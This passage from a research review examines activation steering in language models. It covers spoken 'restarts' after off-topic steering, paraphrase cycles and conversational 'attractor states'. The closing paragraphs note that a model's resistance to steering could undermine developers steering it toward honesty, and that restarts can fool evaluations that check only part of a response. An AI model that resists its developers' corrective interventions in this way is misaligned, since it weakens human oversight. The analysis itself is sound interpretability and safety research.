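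Successful restarts can be most common at intermediate steering strength even without a basin. Suppose that as strength increases, the chance that a response goes off topic rises from 10% to 50% and then 90%, while the chance that an off-topic response restarts successfully falls from 8% to 6% and then 1%. Successful restarts would then make up 0.8%, 3% and 0.9% of all responses. Few responses need correcting when steering is weak, and the model can rarely write a coherent correction when steering is very strong.

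### What triggers a restart and what follows it

McKenzie and colleagues tested whether off-topic text alone could trigger a restart. They took the openings of steered responses from Llama 3.3 70B and had the same model continue them without steering.

| Off-topic opening supplied | Steering | Responses with a restart | Restarts that improved the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | on | 2–3% | about 50% |
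| 500 characters | off | 7.0% | about 95% |
| 1,100 characters | off | 13.5% | about 95% |
| 1,500 characters | off | 11.3% | about 95% |
| 2,000 characters | off | 11.9% | about 95% |

The steered rate is lower than the 7.4% in the main experiment because this test used only prompts that had produced long off-topic passages, which excluded prompts where the model restarted early. Off-topic text alone is enough to trigger a restart, so the model doesn't need to detect the change in its activations. Continued steering makes restarts less common and less successful.

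After a restart, the first few relevant sentences might keep the rest of the response on topic. To test this, the researchers ran a second control on 447 episodes, comparing three kinds of text produced under steering and scoring their relevance with a simpler judge. Text with no relevant opening averaged 8.7. Continuations of an ordinary on-topic passage, matched in length to the model's own correction, averaged 30.4. The text that had originally followed the restart averaged 54.5. Recent on-topic text thus accounts for about half of the gain (22 of 46 points).

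McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the model's own correction may provide better context than an ordinary passage, or that restarting may activate other mechanisms. Selection could also contribute, because they define successful resistance as a restart that improves the score. The original texts may therefore have been chosen partly because they went well, while the comparison texts were new samples. Generating several new continuations from just after each restart phrase, with steering still on, would remove the original texts' advantage.

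They also found 26 sparse autoencoder features whose activity differed between relevant and irrelevant responses. Setting these features to zero reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, while removing comparable random features did not. This shows that the features help produce restarts, but it doesn't show that they move a displaced activation back. About half of the features weren't clearly more active in off-topic text, so the set isn't a simple off-topic detector.

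Adding an instruction to the prompt had a much larger effect. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, the restart rate rose from 7.4% to 31.7%. Successful restarts rose from 3.8% to 14.8% of responses, so about half of restarts succeeded both with and without the instruction. Training Llama 3.1 8B on artificial examples of self-correction also produced more restarts without making them more likely to succeed.

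### Why restart rates don't reveal basins

A low rate of spoken restarts is compatible with strong basins. If the layers removed every push before it affected a word, there would be no errors to correct and the model would never restart. A model with no basins might also never restart, because it doesn't generate corrections. A high rate is no more informative, because a model can restart in response to text it has already generated, whether or not it has basins.

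The rate is even less informative because McKenzie and colleagues chose steering strengths that pushed most first attempts off topic. The main experiment therefore mostly excluded weaker steering that the layers might have absorbed.

The study also didn't measure silent recovery, in which the model gradually returns to the topic without a restart phrase. The researchers tried a second judge to detect it, but didn't use it for their results because the responses it rated highest averaged 8.2 out of 10 from the judge and only 3.3 from a human.

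The method from *VERS* could test for recovery within the layers. An experimenter would run the same finished response through the model with and without steering and measure the distance between the two runs' activations at each layer. If restarts coincide with a return to a basin, the distance in late layers should be smaller after the restart than before it. If the distance stays the same while the text returns to the topic, the recovery must come from the context.

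### Cycles in repeated paraphrasing

The paraphrasing cycles mentioned earlier are better candidates for attractors during generation. In the experiments in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, each paraphrase tended to resemble the one two rounds earlier. The researchers ran 15 rounds and scored this tendency as

τ = 1 − average edit distance between each text and the text two rounds earlier

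where an edit distance of 0 means identical texts. The scores for English sentences included 0.60 for Llama 3 70B and 0.83 for GPT-4o mini. For comparison, a direct paraphrase typically differed from its source by 0.68, which corresponds to a score of 0.32.

Two-step cycles might form for a simple reason. Suppose the model always picks the highest-scoring paraphrase other than the current text, and that A is as good a paraphrase of B as B is of A. After moving from A to B, the model can return to A with the same score, so it moves to a new text C only if C scores higher. With a finite number of texts and no ties, the score can't keep rising, so the model ends up alternating between two texts. This resembles Hopfield's energy argument.

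The experiments roughly meet these conditions. Each round, the researchers generated ten paraphrases and kept the most probable one. In later rounds, consecutive paraphrases became about equally predictable from each other. The cycle weakened when the researchers chose one of the ten at random, so keeping the most probable one contributed to it. When the model also had to avoid the previous version, it settled into a cycle of three.

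The researchers also edited 5% of the text after every round. This reduced the score from 0.77 to 0.73 when they replaced words with synonyms, to 0.66 when they inserted or deleted words, and to 0.62 when they swapped words. The cycle therefore tolerates some disturbance, but because the edits continued, the test doesn't show whether the text would return to its original cycle after a single edit.

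The cycle can reasonably be called an attractor, since the same rule runs repeatedly and the cycle survives small changes. The evidence would be stronger if several paraphrases of one sentence all led to the same cycle. Unlike a Hopfield network, which stores a few patterns, this process probably has a separate cycle for each sentence, because paraphrasing is supposed to preserve meaning.

The prompt also affects whether text stays in one region of meaning. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) ran two 50-step loops with one small model, starting from the same sentence about music. Rewriting the sentence to sound more natural kept the text in a small region of meaning, while summarising and negating it at each step produced no stable region. Tacheny defines an attractor as the centre of a cluster of consecutive, similar texts, so any prompt that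 preserves meaning could produce one, even if disturbed texts don't return to it. The number of clusters in the rewriting loop also fell from five to one as the distance threshold increased.

### Conversations that settle into recurring states

The evidence for attractors in conversations is weaker. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns. Each reply was converted into a vector with a separate text-embedding model, and the average vector for its topic was subtracted. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation started in a region shared by all the models and moved toward one typical of that model. This also happened when the models weren't assigned sides, and repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar places.

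Ko and Geiping's separation score is weaker evidence than the separation of the trajectories over time. The score divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own replies, and they treat values above 1 as a sign of separate basins. But the score can't fall below 1, because the distance between the sets of replies includes the spread within each. For example, if both sets consist of the points −1 and 1, the average squared distance between them is 2 and the spread is 1, so the score is 2 even though the sets are identical. The reported scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08, and half of them were below 2.

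When different models debated each other, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least toward its partners' usual regions, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most. Some of this convergence may occur because replies in the same conversation discuss the same points. Ko and Geiping's term for these regions, "attractor-like", is suitably cautious because the debates don't test whether a conversation returns to its usual region after a disturbance. An experimenter could test this by replacing one copy of a model with a different model for a few turns and then switching back.

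In the best-known example, between 90% and 100% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 turned to subjects such as consciousness, according to Anthropic's 2025 report, as quoted in Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?*. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a third-party summary of results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives figures from 200 conversations per model. Consciousness was the most common topic for Opus 4, but in only about 35% of conversations. For Opus 4.6, the most common topic was performativity, at about 46%. The two figures for Opus 4 may differ because of the opening instructions or how the researchers counted topics, so it is hard to treat either as a fixed property of the model.

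*The Claude Bliss Attractor* proposes that a slight bias toward spiritual topics builds up as two copies of the model respond to each other. If every reply made the theme 20% stronger, it would be about six times as strong after ten replies. This explains how a conversation could reach an extreme state, but doesn't show that it would return there after a change of subject, as it would if the state were an attractor.

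Some uses of "attractor" involve no repeated process. In *Mapping LLM attractor states*, the experimenter asked DeepSeek V3 a question about what it was feeling, once after each of 1,000 existing conversations, and found five clusters in its answers. A commenter objected that the question's wording might have created the clusters. Even if the clusters appeared with other questions, they would show only that the answers fall into groups.

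In a comment under *Models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a reader measured repetition by how much files of models' conversations with themselves could be compressed. The files from several OLMo models were much more repetitive than those from most Claude and GPT models. But repetition alone doesn't show whether a model that is stuck would go back to the same text after a change of topic.

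### Steering over a whole response

A steered model can change its behaviour later in a response, so steering that works on the next token may not last. In their language-steering experiments, Finlayson and colleagues counted only the most likely next token, so their results can't show whether a model steered into Chinese would keep writing in Chinese for a whole paragraph. Researchers should also measure the behaviour at several points in a long response, both while they are steering and after they stop.

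A steering effect probably lasts longer when the steered text fits the conversation. A refusal is a plausible reply to a request, so the model can continue it, whereas a passage about body positions clearly doesn't answer a question about probability. But when Llama continued off-topic openings without steering, at least 86% of its responses contained no explicit restart, although some may have returned to the topic without one. Steering one token toward concepts that fit the prompt to different degrees would test this explanation.

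Resistance to steering could protect a model against an attacker who changes its activations, and the instruction to get back on track might strengthen that protection. It could also interfere with a developer who steers a model toward honesty or away from harmful answers. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the model can't distinguish helpful steering from harmful steering. They haven't tested safety-related behaviours, and their filter removed many abstract features, including the kind that represents refusing a request. Models may be less likely to detect steering with such features than an unexpected passage about body positions.

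Restarts also complicate safety evaluations. Suppose an evaluator steers a model against refusal, and the model starts to comply, then corrects itself and refuses. A test that checks only the opening would count this as compliance, while one that checks only the ending would miss any harmful details the model had already given.
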